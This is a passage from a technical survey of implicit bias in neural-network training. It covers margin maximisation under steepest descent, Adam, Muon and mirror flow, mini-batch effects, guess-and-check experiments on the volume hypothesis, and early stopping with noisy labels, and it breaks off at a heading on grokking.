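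The argument is short when the steps are infinitesimal. Let s be the speed of the weights in the optimiser's norm, and let γ be the maximum margin for that norm. The loss falls at the rate s² under steepest descent. Moving along the maximum-margin direction at unit speed would lower the loss at a rate of at least γ · Loss, since each example contributes its loss times a margin of at least γ. The steepest direction at unit speed lowers the loss at the rate s, which is at least as fast, so s ≥ γ · Loss. Therefore log(1/Loss) grows at the rate s²/Loss, which is at least γs, while the weights' norm grows at a rate of at most s. The smallest margin is at least log(1/Loss), so its ratio to the weights' norm must eventually reach γ.

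With the square loss, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, but other forms of steepest descent need not end at the closest exact fit in their own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a case with three weights and two training examples in which the endpoint depends on the step size, and even tiny steps from zero do not lead to the minimum-norm solution. The result is simpler with the exponential loss because the weights grow without bound, which makes the starting point negligible.

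### Steepest descent in homogeneous networks

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended the result to homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks, under the same assumptions as the gradient flow theorem. Once the total exponential loss falls below 1, the smoothed margin log(1/Loss)/‖θ‖^L never decreases, where ‖θ‖ is now the optimiser's own norm. Every limit point of the weight direction is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for that norm. The result extends to the logistic loss and cross-entropy.

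Lyu and Li split the motion of the weights into perpendicular parts, which only works for the L2 norm. The newer proof replaces this step with an inequality. With s again the speed of the weights in the optimiser's norm, the inner product of the weights with the negative gradient is at most ‖θ‖s. By Euler's identity and the form of the exponential loss, it is also at least L · Loss · log(1/Loss). Hence

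s² / (Loss · log(1/Loss)) ≥ L s/‖θ‖

The left side is the growth rate of log log(1/Loss), and the right side is at least the growth rate of L log ‖θ‖. The difference between these two quantities is the logarithm of the smoothed margin, so the smoothed margin cannot fall. The theorem guarantees only a KKT point because a network's output is not linear in its weights, so we cannot compare the optimiser's progress with that of the best direction, as we could in the linear case.

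### AdaGrad, Adam and the constant in the denominator

Most practitioners use adaptive optimisers, which give each weight its own step size. AdaGrad, an early example, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared derivatives. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite for a linear classifier with the exponential loss. Large derivatives from early in training therefore keep affecting the step sizes, and the direction the weights converge to can depend on the starting point and the learning rate.

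Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the derivative (m) and one of its square (v). Old values fade exponentially, at rates set by two parameters, β₁ for m and β₂ for v. The weight then changes by

−η m/√v

where η is the learning rate. In practice, a small constant, usually 10^(−8), is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

*The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) shows that that constant determines the limit for homogeneous networks trained with the exponential or logistic loss. The theorem covers the optimisers without momentum, so the current derivative replaces m. In Adam and the related method RMSProp, v vanishes as the loss goes to zero, leaving only the constant in the denominator. Both then behave like gradient descent and tend to a KKT point for the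 L2 norm. AdaGrad tends to a KKT point for a weighted L2 norm, with weights that depend on its history. In the paper's experiments, AdaGrad ended with smaller margins than the other two, and its direction was sensitive to the starting point.

Real training usually stops long before the constant dominates, so Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) left it out in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. If the derivatives change slowly, m is close to the current derivative and √v is close to its absolute value, so Adam approximates sign descent. For linear classifiers on separable data, they proved that Adam reaches the maximum L∞ margin. The theorem assumes that each step uses the full dataset, that β₁ ≤ β₂, that the learning rate decays to zero but not too fast, and that every weight has a non-zero derivative at the start. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the bound on the shortfall in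 the margin shrinks like t^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. Under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, each halving requires squaring the training time.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw both behaviours in one run when they trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits, using Adam with its default constant. After the network had fitted the data, the L∞ margin rose first, as under sign descent. It fell, and the L2 margin slowly increased, only after the loss dropped below 10^(−7). Training and test accuracy had levelled off long before then, so the L∞ result describes a typical run better.

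### Adam and Muon with momentum

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the theory of deep networks to optimisers with momentum. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, averages the gradient over recent steps and then sets all non-zero singular values of that average to 1, which is steepest descent with momentum under the spectral norm.

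| Optimiser | Size of the weights in the limiting problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | L2 norm |
| Adam without its constant | L∞ norm |
| Muon on every layer | Largest spectral norm of any layer |
| Muon on matrices, Adam on other weights | Larger of the L∞ norm of the other weights and r times the largest spectral norm |

In the last row, r is Adam's learning rate divided by Muon's. Halving Muon's learning rate therefore changes which margin training favours, as well as how fast training goes.

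The theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges, that the limit has a positive margin, and that the network's output is continuously differentiable in the weights. Networks with squared ReLUs meet the differentiability assumption, but ordinary ReLU networks do not. The result still holds for ordinary ReLU networks if each hidden unit eventually stops switching between zero and positive on every training example. In the paper's MNIST experiments, the ReLU networks appeared to violate this condition.

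The learning rate must also fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum over time grows without limit. If it is proportional to t^α, the weights can grow like t^(α+1) and the outputs like t^(L(α+1)). The gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, so the running averages can track it only if the outputs change more and more slowly. This requires L(α + 1) < 1, which is equivalent to α < 1/L − 1.

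Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Averaged over ten runs, normalised gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the largest L∞ margin, followed by Adam. The ranking also held for ordinary ReLUs, which suggests that the smoothness assumption is stronger than necessary.

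### Mirror flow and the number of active units

Mirror flow changes the norm by making each weight's speed depend on its current size. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the equation

d/dt ∇R(θ) = −∇Loss(θ)

where R is a strictly convex function. Choosing R = ½‖θ‖² gives gradient flow. With a function called the hyperbolic entropy, each derivative is multiplied by √(θ² + λ), where λ is a positive constant, so large weights move faster than small ones. With R = (1/p)Σ|θ|^p + (λ/2)Σθ² and p > 2, large weights move more slowly.

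For homogeneous networks trained with the exponential loss, once the loss is below 1, the hyperbolic entropy leads to a KKT point for the L1 norm. The second choice leads to one for the Lp norm, which raises absolute values to the power p before summing them. Unlike the theorem on Adam and Muon, these results do not assume that the direction converges.

The choice affects how many hidden units a two-layer network uses. Suppose two identical units, each contributing half the output, replace a single unit. This multiplies the objective of the limiting problem by 1.41 for the L1 norm, 1 for L2 and 0.71 for L3. The hyperbolic entropy therefore favours a few large units, while p = 3 favours many smaller ones.

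Jacobs and Montúfar trained student networks with 100 hidden units on data labelled by a teacher network with three. The table gives average margins over six runs.

| Training method | L1 margin (× 10^(−6)) | L2 margin (× 10^(−4)) | L3 margin (× 10^(−4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic entropy | 33.1 | 2.76 | 4.55 |
| Gradient descent | 1.83 | 2.94 | 13.4 |
| p = 3 | 1.19 | 2.91 | 17.6 |

Each method achieved the largest margin under its own norm, though the differences in the L2 margin were small. To get these results, the researchers had to raise the learning rate as the loss fell. With a large λ, the weights behave as they would under gradient flow until they are very large. For the hyperbolic entropy with n weights, the estimated time to get past this stage grows like exp((√λ n)^L), which is impractically long unless λ is about 1/n² or smaller.

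### Small batches can remove the preference for hard examples

Most of these theorems apply to optimisers that compute the gradient from the whole training set at every step. Li, Tang and Zou (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* that smaller batches can change the result completely, even for linear classifiers. They consider normalised steepest descent, in which the length of each step depends only on the learning rate, not on the size of the gradient.

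One of their counterexamples amounts to two label-adjusted examples such as (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). Starting from zero weights, sign descent with the full gradient moves along (1, 1), which classifies both examples correctly. If each step uses a single example, every step is a multiple of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the weights always have the form (c, −c). The margins are then 1.1c and −1.1c, so at least one example is always misclassified or on the boundary, whatever the learning rate or order of examples.

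Taking the sign of a single example's gradient discards the factor e^(−u) that gives more weight to examples with small margins. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps this factor and, with small enough steps, still reaches the maximum L2 margin on separable data. In another construction by Li and colleagues, normalised steps on single examples fit the data, but the limiting direction depends on the number of examples in each class, not on which examples are hardest.

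Momentum helps because it averages gradients from several batches before normalising them. The theorem guarantees a margin of

γ − 2(1 − β₁) m(m² − 1)R

where γ is the maximum margin, m is the number of batches in one pass through the data, and R bounds the size of the inputs. This is very cautious. With ten batches and β₁ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19.8R, while γ can never exceed 2R, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet in an experiment with 200 artificial examples and exactly these settings, the weights did approach the maximum L2 margin. They failed to do so without momentum and came only part of the way with β₁ = 0.5. Correcting each batch's gradient with a full gradient computed once per pass restored the maximum margin in every case, as a further theorem predicts.

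The margin Adam maximises also depends on the batch size. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam reaches the maximum L2 margin when it uses one example per step, but the maximum L∞ margin when it uses the full dataset. On general datasets, the norm in which one-example-per-step Adam maximises the margin depends on the data. They found that batch size did not change the margin Signum maximises in this way.

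### Adam under a constant learning rate

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) examines the slower decay that their earlier theorem excluded. With a learning rate proportional to t^α, the outcome depends on α and the number of layers. The table gives the ranges for three layers.

| Exponent α | Norm in Adam's limiting problem |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | L∞, for smooth networks |
| −0.67 to −0.17 | L∞, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries |
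| Above −0.17, including a constant rate | A weighted L2 norm that depends on the run |

These results again leave out Adam's constant and assume that the loss goes to zero and the L2 margin stays above some positive number.

The change comes from the running average v, which can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step. When the learning rate decays slowly, the gradient soon shrinks faster than √v, which makes Adam's steps smaller. The gradient and √v then come to shrink at the same rate, with the loss falling by a factor of about √β₂ per step. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the loss takes about 2,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, whatever the learning rate.

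In the table's last row, large gradients from early in training never become negligible in v compared with later ones, so the ratios between the weights' step sizes settle at values that depend on those early gradients. Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent with a different fixed step size for each weight, much as AdaGrad does. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm can describe the limits of all such runs. With the same data and exponential loss, changing only the starting point can move the limiting direction continuously.

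In the experiments, three-layer ReLU networks classified 1,024 MNIST images as even or odd. The fastest-decaying learning rate, with α = −0.7, produced the largest L∞ margin. With α = −0.1 or a constant rate, the margin was small and kept falling. The order was the same with ordinary initial weights and the default constant of 10^(−8), and it held until the loss reached 10^(−10) or training reached a million steps.

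### What the loss still decides

An exponential tail still matters when the optimiser uses another norm. For example, when sign descent trains on the label-adjusted examples (3, −1) and (−1, 2) in infinitesimal steps, the two examples' contributions to the first weight's gradient come to cancel. This requires the loss to be three times as steep at the second example's margin as at the first's. Under the exponential loss, the margins then differ by log 3, so their ratio tends to 1 as they grow. The direction tends to (0.75, 1), which has the maximum L∞ margin of 1.25. Under the loss 1/u, the ratio of the margins stays at √3, and the direction tends to (0.94, 1), which has an L∞ margin of 1.06.

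The exponential tail thus pushes training towards a maximum margin, while the optimiser determines the norm used to measure that margin. This supports the MIT group's statement that the hidden constraint comes from gradient descent and the loss together. But the push also depends on the optimiser. Normalised steps on single examples can remove the extra weight on hard examples, and Adam with a constant learning rate can retain the influence of the starting point, which an exponential-type loss would otherwise erase.

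### Whether the norm affects test error

The optimiser can affect generalisation even when the loss has no exponential tail. Gunasekar and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues (2017) in which neural networks trained with the square loss tended to generalise worse under adaptive methods than under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, even when both reached a global minimum of the training loss.

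For mirror flow, Jacobs and Montúfar compared validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a 16-layer VGG network without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation. Gradient descent and the p = 10 version both reached 81.26%, and the hyperbolic entropy reached 81.96%. This gain of 0.7 points is less than twice the reported spread of 0.41 points across three runs. The comparison uses the best setting for each method, and both gradient descent and the p = 10 version diverged at the higher of the two learning rates tested. The norm had a clearer effect on the weights, since the network trained with the hyperbolic entropy lost less accuracy when they removed its smallest weights.

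Tsilivis and colleagues tested the link between margin and test accuracy more directly. They labelled random inputs with a small, sparse network and trained wider two-layer networks on this data. Because the labelling network was sparse, they expected coordinate descent, which favours a small L1 norm, to generalise best and sign descent worst. Coordinate descent did generalise well in more runs, but those runs did not always have the largest L1 margins.

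Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks with gradient descent until every training example was classified correctly, then switched to one of the other methods. Switching to sign descent left test accuracy the same or slightly lower. Switching to coordinate descent helped slightly, but far less than using it from the start. The L1 margins after this switch were smaller than in runs that used gradient descent throughout, so a larger margin can't explain the improvement. They conclude that the early stage of training, before the margin theorems apply, probably matters a great deal for generalisation in this setting.

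## From 2019: experiments that separate architecture from training

If networks generalised only because of the loss or the optimiser, weights chosen without either should predict badly. The guess-and-check procedure tests this by drawing all the weights at random, keeping a draw only if it classifies every training example correctly, and measuring the test accuracy of the networks that remain. It computes no gradients, and it needs no loss function because it accepts or rejects a network by its classifications alone.

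Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used such experiments in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to argue for what they call the volume hypothesis. They propose that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data take up far more volume than those that predict badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are so common. This view builds on reasoning from a few years earlier about the functions that random weights compute.

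### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Many different weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that simple functions have the most. They studied networks that take a few binary inputs and return 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are 128 possible input patterns, so one can write a function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such strings. The complexity K of a function is roughly the length to which one can compress its string. The probability that random weights compute a function f then has an upper bound of the form

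P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. If most real tasks are also fairly simple, this bias would favour the right functions before any training takes place.

A short calculation shows how such a bias can limit test error. Suppose that a random draw computes the correct function with probability p. The correct function fits any training set without label noise, so a draw fits with probability at least p. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Therefore

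chance that an accepted network has error above ε ≤ e^(−εn) / p

If p is one in a million, 170 examples reduce this chance to about 4% for an error of 10%. The number of weights matters only through p. Berchenko and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues developed bounds of this kind in 2024, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

Extra weights need not make p much smaller. Suppose a network with w units per layer computes the correct function, and we copy it into a network with W units in each of D layers. We have to fix the weights entering the w copied units in each layer, about wWD in all. The weights entering the other units can take any values, because they don't affect the copied units. With W = 100, D = 4 and w = 5, the large network has about 40,000 weights, of which the copy fixes 2,000. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, p is at least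 3^(−2000), and an error of 10% requires about 22,000 examples. A classical count over all settings of the 40,000 weights would require about 440,000.

Because an exact copy has zero probability when weights are continuous, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) counts weights close enough to a copy to compute nearly the same function. It proves that if a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a randomly chosen fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not depend on an optimiser, and a version for classification does not depend on a loss function. But the bound still grows with W, so it explains why extra width does little harm but not why it helps. The bound is also weak for noisy data. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, it is of the order of W times that fraction, which is already about 1 when W = 100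 and 1% of the labels are wrong.

### Changing the bias towards simple functions

To show that this bias causes good generalisation, one has to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes. This is hard in homogeneous ReLU networks because scaling the weights leaves every classification the same, so drawing larger random weights can't change P(f). In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the ReLU with tanh, which is not homogeneous because it flattens out for large inputs. Increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias.

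Ten-layer networks were trained on 64 of the 128 input patterns until they made no training errors, then tested on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. On very complex ones, both kinds did badly. Choosing at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training patterns was no better than guessing.

Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. However, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each one must halve to keep the total probability the same at every level of complexity. In the networks with a standard deviation of 1, it roughly halved. If it fell by a factor of only 1.5 per bit, functions with 100 more bits of complexity would together be about 3 trillion times more likely than the simpler ones, and random weights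 would nearly always give a complex function.

A complication is that the larger weights were also the starting point for gradient descent, and a poor starting point can spoil training by itself. Mingard and colleagues addressed this in an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They used the random-weight probabilities and the training data to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, without simulating any training. The prediction reproduced the main trends for both kinds of network.

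### Comparing sampled networks with trained ones

The 2018 paper made a small comparison of this sort for a single Boolean target. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using two-class versions of MNIST and other image, text and radar datasets. They identified each network by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test examples. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points and counted how often each labelling appeared. They then estimated how often the same labelling would appear if they drew random weights and kept only those that fitted the training data.

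The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, even though those under random sampling ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. This held for stochastic gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad and other optimisers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias towards good solutions, though the optimiser and its settings made small, measurable differences.

Drawing the random networks directly was impractical, because fitting even a modest training set by chance takes far too many attempts. The experiments instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. Critics have pointed out that networks in use are not infinitely wide. A more serious limitation for the margin theory is that training in the main experiments stopped at the first epoch with zero training error, while the theorems for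 homogeneous networks describe what happens after that point.

### Guess and check on real networks

Chiang and colleagues drew the weights directly, sampling each one uniformly between −1 and 1. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on tasks with two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. They found weights that classified every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. The tasks therefore leave plenty of room for overfitting, although Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call them very simple in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

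Random draws rarely produced anything so bad. Chiang and colleagues found that networks from guess and check reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and did much better than linear models. Guess and check was too slow for larger training sets, so they used searches that change the weights by trial and error. These reached similar accuracy without gradients, but they acknowledged that such searches are not direct evidence about volume.

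The comparison grouped networks by training loss, but the raw loss of a fitted homogeneous ReLU network is arbitrary, because scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each layer's weights by their norm before computing the loss, and compared only networks whose normalised losses fell in the same range.

The slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, note that without this grouping, gradient descent would do much better, because most random networks have a high normalised loss. Grouping thus removes one of the main things gradient descent might contribute, finding fitted networks with a low normalised loss. In the experiments, test accuracy kept improving as this loss fell, even among networks with no training errors. A low normalised loss goes with large normalised margins, so in this respect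 the results support the margin account.

### Peleg and Hein's reply

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and traced much of the agreement to the scale of the initial weights. The table gives average test accuracy at telling handwritten zeros from sevens after training on 16 images. The last row comes from a separate sample of 500 random networks, which averaged 82.5% before the extra training.

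| How the networks were obtained | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8 |
| Gradient descent, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| Gradient descent, standard initial scale | 96.3 |
| Guess and check, then gradient descent | 95 |

The scale of the random weights does not affect guess and check in a homogeneous network. The LeNets had biases, so this is only approximately true of them, but the accuracy of the random networks hardly changed in the experiments. Gradient descent, however, is very sensitive to scale. Kaiming initialisation, the usual formula, gives each weight a standard deviation of √(2/m), where m is the number of inputs to the unit. For the full LeNet without biases, weights between −1 and 1 produce outputs about 1,100 times larger than Kaiming initialisation does.

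With outputs that large, the cross-entropy and its gradient are close to zero as soon as every image is on the correct side of the boundary. Training then nearly stops, even though some images are still close to the boundary relative to the size of the outputs. With an exponential-type loss, the starting scale would not matter in the limit of infinite training, but these runs lasted 60 epochs, or 480 steps of two images each.

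The last row of the table is the most relevant to the margin theory. Its networks started with no training errors, and nearly all of them improved when Peleg and Hein continued to train them with cross-entropy. Gradient descent therefore moved them from the region where most fitted networks lie to a smaller one where networks predict better. This contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis, at least for 16 images.

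A wider margin explains only part of the improvement. After one epoch from a standard initialisation, networks trained by gradient descent had normalised losses similar to those of the random networks. Even when Peleg and Hein compared networks with the same normalised loss, the trained ones classified more test images correctly.

### How the normalisation changed the result for width

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that random networks improve with width, which would mean architecture alone explains the benefit of extra weights. Peleg and Hein showed that this finding depends on the normalisation.

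A network with a single hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 outputs 1 at x = 1. Each layer has norm 1, and the normalised logistic loss is 0.313. Adding 99 units with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0 leaves the function unchanged but raises the first layer's norm to 10, so the normalised output drops to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.644. To get back to 0.313, the wider network would have to compute a function with a larger output relative to its slope. Comparing narrow and wide networks at equal normalised loss can therefore make the wide ones look better.

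Peleg and Hein instead divided by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. In the example, this constant is 1 for both networks. Lyu and Li's lower bound on robustness uses the same kind of ratio. Because the constant is hard to compute, Peleg and Hein used the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. At equal values of this second normalised loss, wider random networks were less accurate, the opposite of the earlier result.

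The normalised margin has the same problem. In their MNIST experiments, Lyu and Li divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms. This is reasonable for following one network through training but unreliable for comparing networks of different widths.

Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, without grouping networks by loss, because the answer depended on the normalisation. They used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, and produced 100 fitted networks by each method for every training set size. The LeNets used on MNIST had from 269 to 43,746 parameters.

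Networks trained by gradient descent became clearly more accurate as width increased. The accuracy of random networks stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random draw fitted the training images did not change with width. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent, which also found larger distances to the boundary in wider networks. Training the narrowest network on 400 images produced a solution that fitted all of them and generalised well, so good solutions existed at that width, but gradient descent did not find them from a few images.

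By contrast, adding layers always made random networks less accurate, and it made trained ones less accurate or left their accuracy unchanged. Random draws also fitted the training images less often as depth increased. Since random and trained networks showed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well with enough data.

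### Other studies of width, depth and data

The results of later studies conflict with these findings about random networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results for matrix factorisation, which recovers a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. Pakman and colleagues studied small convolutional ReLU networks in which every weight is −1 or 1.

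| Study | Random networks, greater width | Random networks, greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better | Mixed |

The results don't contradict one another outright, because the models and tasks differ too much, but together they rule out a simple general statement about how architecture affects random solutions.

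Pakman and colleagues mainly studied the amount of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images in most experiments, whereas Yang and colleagues, with much larger training sets, had found that typical low-loss networks predict about as well as trained ones, or better. To study training set sizes between these, Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The strength of this avoidance gives an estimate of how many weight settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

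The table shows test accuracies in per cent for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The random column gives the most common accuracy among all weight settings that make no errors on the training data.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent, small batches | Gradient descent, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
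| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles the earlier results. On MNIST, when each training step uses all the images, the advantage falls from 30 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. But the random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. These figures therefore do not show whether the advantage would disappear with enough data.

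### What the experiments can show about the loss

Guess and check accepts networks without using a loss, so the loss can't explain the accuracy of the random networks it finds. For zeros and sevens, these networks reach 82.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance. That is roughly 70% of the improvement that well-initialised gradient descent achieves. Peleg and Hein describe the rest as the bias of stochastic gradient descent, but they trained only with cross-entropy, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the loss.

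Some of the other work did vary the loss. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues used both cross-entropy and the square loss, and found that trained networks resembled sampled ones under each. In the 2025 paper, other loss functions gave broadly the same behaviour on Boolean functions. Both results agree with Hui and Belkin's finding that cross-entropy and the square loss gave similar accuracies on much larger networks. Both are weaker evidence about exponential tails, because the tail has little time to affect the network when training stops at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

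*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues also hold with the square loss in place of cross-entropy. The results disappear with an architecture designed as an "unbiased learner", without the usual preference for simple functions. This suggests that random networks generalise because of their architecture. Replacing the loss is a weak test, however, because in random sampling the loss only helps to decide which sampled networks to accept or compare.

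The improvement from 82.5% to 95% shows that it can help to keep changing the weights after the last training error has gone. The loss max(0, −u) is zero for every correct classification, so it would have left all 500 networks unchanged. But the square loss would have kept changing them until the outputs matched the labels, so the improvement doesn't show that an exponential tail is necessary. Continuing to train the same 500 networks with several losses would be a more direct test, but none of these studies did this.

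Larger experiments of this kind are infeasible because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training images. A random function with ten classes fits 600 images with probability 10^(−600), and the whole CIFAR-10 training set with probability 10^(−50,000). Random networks are more likely to fit the data than random functions, but not by enough to make direct sampling practical.

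Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks with far too many weights generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others. The sampling experiments suggest that architecture explains much of the first, but differences in how well networks generalise can still matter a great deal in practice. In Peleg and Hein's example, the random networks misclassified about one test image in six, and the well-trained ones about one in 27.

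## Finite training, 2019 to 2026: early stopping, rounding errors and delayed generalisation

The margin theorems describe what happens as training time goes to infinity. Real training runs stop much sooner, often while the weight direction is still changing. Stopping then may do no harm. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment of 2019, the margin was still growing after 10,000 epochs, but test accuracy did not improve after epoch 38. When labels are noisy, stopping early can even help. On some artificial tasks, however, nearly all the useful learning happens after the network has fitted its training data, and rounding errors can stop this learning early.

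### Noisy labels and early stopping

An input often does not fully determine its label. Two patients with the same test results may have different outcomes. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain results have the label +1. The output with the lowest expected logistic loss is then log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Multiplying the weights of a linear classifier by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the output to 8.5. The corresponding probability is 0.9998, and the expected loss rises from 0.61 to 2.54. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the true ones, so growing weights can make a calibrated classifier badly miscalibrated even if its predicted classes stay the same.

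In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. Each input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is the true weight vector, so even the best classifier mislabels a constant share of inputs. If the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, the training data are still separable, and gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to the maximum-margin direction.

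For every problem of this kind, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is calibrated. As the number of examples grows, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones and its error rate approaches the lowest possible. Training stops when the training loss falls to the level that w*, or a simplified version of it, achieves on the same data. This stopping time depends on knowing w*, so the theorem does not provide a practical method.

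The proof uses an inequality for gradient descent from zero weights on any smooth convex loss, with a small step size η. For any comparison vector u,

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + Loss(w(t)) ≤ Loss(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

While w(t) has a higher training loss than u, it is no further from u than zero is, so its length is at most 2‖u‖. Stopping when the two losses are equal therefore gives weights that fit the training data as well as u does, and standard bounds on test error for short weight vectors apply.

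If training continues without limit, the growing weights drive the expected logistic loss on new data to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

Shrinking the weights afterwards would remove the infinite loss but not the classification errors. Wu and colleagues identify a class of problems with n examples in roughly n log n dimensions, only a few of which affect the label. In these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate that exceeds the minimum by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. Gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many examples to get equally close to the minimum.

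The bound applies to every classifier that fits all the labels, regardless of the loss, optimiser or margin. It depends on the noise and the type of data. Muthukumar and others proved that maximum-margin classifiers predict well on some high-dimensional data, and Wu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result. For data without noise, the known error bounds for early-stopped gradient descent show no benefit from stopping.

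Early stopping also resembles an explicit penalty. For any smooth convex loss, the weight vector after t steps of size η is at most 45 degrees from the one that minimises Loss(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt), and between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. A thousand steps of size 0.1 thus correspond roughly to λ = 0.01. Rosset and colleagues had described the limit of a vanishing penalty, whereas this comparison holds at every stage of training.

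The weight direction can move closer to the maximum-margin direction long before it converges. Bao measures their agreement by the cosine of the angle between them. For inputs of length at most 1 and a maximum margin γ, gradient descent with small steps brings this cosine up to about γ, or about √γ on favourable datasets, without waiting for the slow 1/log t convergence. The proof cannot guarantee a higher cosine. With γ = 0.1, √γ is about 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, still far from the maximum-margin direction. The time given in the proof also grows doubly exponentially as γ shrinks, so it is of little use for estimating how long training takes. In Bao's simulations, the direction levelled off early, at a cosine above γ, while the norm kept growing. Early agreement is useful only if the maximum-margin direction predicts well, which is not guaranteed when labels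 are noisy.

### Grokking and the two biases behind it

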